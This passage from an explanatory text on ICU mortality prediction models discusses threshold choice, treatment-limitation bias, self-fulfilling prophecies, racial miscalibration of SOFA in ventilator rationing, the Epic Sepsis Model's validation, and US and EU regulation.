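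Fairness results may not hold at a new hospital or in a new period. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) examines this in models that predict death among heart failure patients. The models were trained on MIMIC-IV and on Stanford patients from 2016 to 2019, then tested on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024.

Recalibrating all patients by the same amount can worsen calibration for a small group. Suppose the calibration intercept at the new hospital is −0.6 for a large group and −0.1 for a small one, and the analyst shifts everyone's logits by −0.5. The intercepts become −0.1 and +0.4. The small group's predictions were nearly correct before the shift, but afterwards its odds of death are about 1.5 times what the model predicts.

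## Using a mortality model in patient care

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if someone acts on it, so the same error can be a nuisance or fatal depending on how the model is used.

### One threshold, three uses

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, counted deaths by SOFA score in 111,885 ICU admissions of Black and White patients in eICU. Scaled down to 1,000 admissions, about 88 of which ended in death, their counts give these results:

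| Flag patients with a score of | Flagged | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 321 | 64 | 24 | 257 |
| 9 or more | 122 | 40 | 49 | 82 |
| 12 or more | 39 | 20 | 69 | 20 |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.) Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a score of 6 or more.

In **earlier review**, a senior doctor visits each flagged patient. At 15 minutes each, the 321 visits take about 80 hours away from other patients. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms, since there are four false ones for every real one. The 24 patients who die without being flagged still get ordinary care, so they are worse off only if the lack of an alarm reassures someone.

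**Conversations about the goals of care** are more delicate. A doctor asks flagged patients or their families which treatments the patient would want if their condition worsened. Some of the 24 missed patients may die without anyone having asked, perhaps after treatment they would have refused. But a false alarm can do more harm, because a family given a poor prognosis may agree to stop treating someone who would have recovered. Four in five flagged patients survive, so a flag justifies asking about a patient's wishes but not suggesting that treatment stop.

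In **triage**, false alarms are the deadliest error. If beds are so scarce that the hospital denies them to flagged patients, it turns away 257 people who survived with intensive care, some of whom would die without it. The 24 patients whose deaths the model failed to predict get beds but die anyway, and those beds might have helped someone else.

For earlier review, the threshold follows from how the hospital weighs the two errors. If reviewing a patient who would otherwise die is worth k times the cost of a needless review, a review is worthwhile when k · p > 1 − p, or

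p > 1/(k + 1),

where p is the predicted risk. With k = 9, the threshold is 10%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

No threshold of predicted mortality can settle triage, because the decision depends on how much an ICU bed would lower each patient's risk. Suppose patient A has a 10% risk of death with intensive care and 15% without it, while patient B has a 40% risk with it and 90% without. A bed lowers B's risk by 50 percentage points and A's by 5, yet a triage plan that favours low predicted mortality gives the bed to A. A model trained on MIMIC-IV can't estimate the risk without intensive care, since everyone in its cohort was in an ICU.

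### Deaths that follow a decision

Most ICU deaths follow a decision to limit treatment. Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, studied 9,083 ICU admissions from mid-2019 to December 2020 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where MIMIC-IV's data were collected. Of the 1,259 patients who died, 92% had an order limiting treatment. For 70%, the order was for comfort measures only, meaning staff relieve pain and distress but no longer try to prolong life.

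Many of these patients would have died whatever the staff did. Among White patients, for example, the median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death was only 7.9 hours. For others, the decision may have determined the outcome. If L is 1 when doctors limit treatment and 0 otherwise, the risk that a model learns is

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(L = 1 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, L = 1) + P(L = 0 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, L = 0).

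Suppose 70% of patients with a certain brain injury die under full treatment. If doctors at one hospital limit treatment for half of all patients with the injury, and all of those patients die, recorded mortality is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. If doctors at another hospital limit treatment for only a fifth, it is 76%. The difference comes entirely from the doctors' decisions.

When doctors withdraw life support, nobody can tell from the data whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models that predict recovery after cardiac arrest and differ in how they handle these patients. For 19.6% of the sample, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The models also ranked the patients differently, so shifting all the probabilities up or down would not remove the disagreement.

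A model's inputs can also reflect doctors' expectations. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes models for about 42.9 million hospitalisations that used only administrative data and care-team activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their performance came close to published results for models using full records. Using a test order already on the record isn't leakage, but the resulting prediction may only reflect what doctors already suspect.

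A first-day mortality model's performance is worth reporting separately for patients who had no treatment limits by hour 24. In this group, the model's performance can't come from detecting decisions to limit treatment that doctors have already made, although later decisions still affect the outcome.

### Race and care at the end of life

If doctors and families make these decisions differently for different groups, the recorded deaths will carry that difference into the model. Siddiqui's team found several differences among the patients who died:

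| At the time of death | White | Black | Race unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 717 | 166 | 286 |
| Comfort measures only | 74.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| On dialysis | 14.8% | 23.5% | 19.9% |
| Breathing tube | 43.5% | 41.0% | 50.7% |
| Palliative care consultation | 30.4% | 31.9% | 19.9% |

Black patients more often died while still on dialysis, and their median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death was 10.3 hours. These patterns could reflect the patients' wishes, what doctors offered them, or a lack of trust, but the records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

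Siddiqui and colleagues report no significant difference in comfort care between Black and White patients after adjusting for age and severity. But the confidence intervals for that analysis are too narrow to come from 1,259 deaths. The analysis probably included survivors, so it mixes a patient's chance of dying with the care that dying patients received, and it remains unclear whether comfort care differed between Black and White patients who died.

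Patients of unknown race are again a problem, because they made up 22.7% of those who died but 11.5% of those who survived. The team read the charts of 258 patients looking for the missing race and found it for only 14%.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Suppose a hospital adopts a model trained on the brain-injury patients above and starts limiting treatment whenever predicted risk exceeds 80%. It has 100 of these patients and 900 others with a 5% risk:

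| | Predicted deaths | Deaths before the rule | Deaths after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk patients | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| 900 low-risk patients | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Under the rule, 15 people die who would have lived, and the model's AUROC goes up. The only warning sign is that more patients die than predicted. An analyst who treats this as ordinary drift and recalibrates the model will raise the predicted risk to 100% and make the model look perfect.

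van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. When the AUROC changes, the direction of the change has a different meaning in each situation:

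| New rule | Before the rule | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only high-risk patients | Nobody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Everybody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Nobody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Everybody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row applies to a warning that triggers extra treatment. If the treatment works, more of the flagged patients survive, so the model's AUROC falls and it appears to rank patients less well. A hospital that switched off the warning for this reason would be removing a tool that saved lives. The last row applies to rationing, where a rising AUROC means that the patients who lost treatment are dying as predicted.

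Stable calibration isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, then either no treatment changed or the changes made no difference to outcomes. In their simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when the effect of treatment did not differ greatly between the two groups.

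Real ICUs are more complicated than these proofs because doctors already treat some patients and not others, for reasons the data only partly record. The table is therefore a poor way to judge a real model from its AUROC alone. It does show that a hospital has to monitor each group's deaths and treatment decisions as well as the model's accuracy.

### SOFA and the rationing of ventilators

Miller and colleagues applied three SOFA-based rationing plans to the eICU admissions. The plans came from Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland, and were widely imitated during Covid-19. The Pennsylvania plan gave the highest priority to patients with scores below 6. In this group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died, so the score overstated the risk of Black patients relative to White patients.

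To estimate how many Black patients the plans would wrongly turn away, the team raised the threshold for Black patients by two points, the increase needed for Black and White patients who qualified to have the same mortality after adjustment for hospital. In a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania plan, the higher threshold would have let in another 2,601 of the 16,688 Black admissions (15.6%).

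That figure is probably too high, because the method equalises the average risk of everyone who qualifies, while a fair cutoff depends on the risk of patients close to it. At SOFA scores of 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Mortality among White patients rises to 23.8% at scores of 9 to 11, or nearly 4 percentage points for each SOFA point, so the gap corresponds to less than half a SOFA point. At scores of 9 to 11, mortality was slightly higher among Black patients (26.2%) than White patients, though this may be due to chance.

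The direction of the error at low scores is better supported. It stayed the same when the team adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and when the team included only patients with no limits on treatment, so end-of-life decisions don't fully explain the error. The kidney component probably contributes, since Black patients had lower mortality than White patients with the same kidney score.

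Studies of Covid-19 patients are less consistent. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of Yale's hospitals, Black patients had greater odds of scoring 6 or more. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found no sign that Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score, age and other characteristics (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.77 to 1.54).

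The hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV's data came close to using such a plan. In April and May 2020, its network scored ICU patients at six hospitals, combining SOFA with a doctor's judgment of long-term survival. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). The network had enough beds and ventilators and never used the scores.

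In-hospital mortality was 26.6% for Black patients and 20.8% for White patients, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because the Black patients may have been sicker. But even when the model's predictions are right, a plan for using them can widen an existing inequality if one group arrives at the ICU in worse health.

SOFA may be too weak a predictor for this purpose. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied patients on life support at 22 hospitals, and 90% of the patients had Covid-19. In the hospitals set aside for testing, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. It predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and 14% for those over 80, of whom 31% died.

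Adding age raised the AUROC to 0.62 but did little for Black patients in the test hospitals. Their predicted mortality fell only from 13.6% to 13.4%, when 12.0% died. The new score is

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18),

so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 28-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets 14.6, and a 78-year-old with a score of 4 gets 19.6. The younger patient would therefore get the ventilator despite much worse organ failure. Whether a hospital should ration care this way is a moral and legal question that a higher AUROC can't answer.

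### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a prediction model in routine hospital use concerns sepsis, not death. Epic, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUROC was 0.63 in an outside test on about 38,000 hospitalisations, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

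Per 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients had sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 181 patients, only 22 of whom had sepsis. The other 159 alerts were false alarms, and the model missed 44 patients who had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before use (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on any threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, which is a real benefit, though small compared with the nearly 7,000 hospitalisations flagged.

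Part of the disagreement is about what the model should predict. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and its onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had acted. Yang and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were also excluded, the AUROC was 0.47, so the model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors began to respond.

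Epic released a second version in 2022, built with boosted trees and tuned to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
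| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better, and most of its performance remains when the test stops at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. But a hospital can't simply use another hospital's threshold. In Michigan, a cutoff of 14 was needed to catch 60% of cases, and Emory's cutoff of 37 would flag far fewer patients. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

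Wong and colleagues found no large differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity other than those due to different sepsis rates. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Evidence that predictions help patients

No mortality model trained on MIMIC-IV seems to have reached routine care, and no randomised trial seems to have tested whether showing ICU staff a predicted risk of death changes how many patients die. The prospective evaluation of Epic's second version measured accuracy, not the effect on deaths.

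The most encouraging result is for sepsis in emergency departments, where HealthITAnalytics reports that mortality fell by 17% after the University of California San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed to the drop. Emergency departments can also treat suspected sepsis with antibiotics, whereas a high predicted risk of death doesn't indicate any particular treatment.

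van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, in which some caregivers see the predictions and others don't. Randomising individual patients works less well because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start treating the others differently.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall in mortality from 11% to 10%, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, takes about

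(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.90)/0.01² ≈ 14,700

patients in each arm. Randomising whole units increases this number, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. A cheaper first step is to run the model silently, so that it scores current patients but nobody sees the results. This tests its accuracy and the data feed without influencing care, but it can't show whether the predictions help.

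### What the law requires

In the US, a mortality model may count as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. This is easy with a points score, but a model that displays only a probability, such as "34%", would be unlikely to qualify.

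A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination through patient care decision support tools, including paper scores as well as software. Health providers that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Most MIMIC-IV models use age and sex. SOFA uses none of the listed inputs, so the duty to identify tools would not apply to it, although the general ban on discrimination still does.

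Rules against discrimination can also conflict with accuracy. Hermsen and colleagues note that many states removed age from their rationing plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, even though age predicted death better than SOFA did.

Regulators have mainly asked developers to monitor a model's performance after approval. In 2023, van Amsterdam's team criticised US and European guidance for focusing on predictive accuracy, which can stay high while a model harms patients.

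The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes medical AI as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment under the EU's medical device rules. Its training, validation and test data must then be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must reflect the setting where the system will be used. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a later date may now apply.

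A developer who wanted to sell a MIMIC-IV model to hospitals in Portugal would have to explain why patients from one Boston hospital represent theirs. The most direct answer would be results from testing the model on the Portuguese hospitals' own patients. The explanation becomes harder if the developer has also excluded everyone of unknown race or everyone who left the ICU within 48 hours from the data, since the Portuguese hospitals treat such patients too.
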